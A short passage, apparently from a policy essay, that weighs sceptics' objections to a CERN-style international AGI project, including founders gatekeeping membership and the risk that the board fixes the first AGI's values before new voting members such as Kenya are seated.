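Sceptics would also point out that the founders write the criteria for full membership. They could demand security that only rich countries can afford, or inspect a candidate for years, while citing their associates as proof of openness. CERN's record partly supports the sceptics, because Cyprus has been waiting since 2009. In the scheme above, the founders would have to gather votes to refuse a qualified state, instead of just doing nothing, and they could pay for the secure rooms and staff that Kenya would need to qualify. It would also help if independent inspectors judged the candidates.

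Even so, two years as an associate may be too long, because the board might choose the first AGI's values before any associate had a vote. The founders could avoid this by waiving the waiting period for the first few new voting members and promising in the treaty not to choose the values until these members had taken their seats. If the founders refused to make that promise, sceptics would have good reason to dismiss the path from associate to voting member as tokenism.
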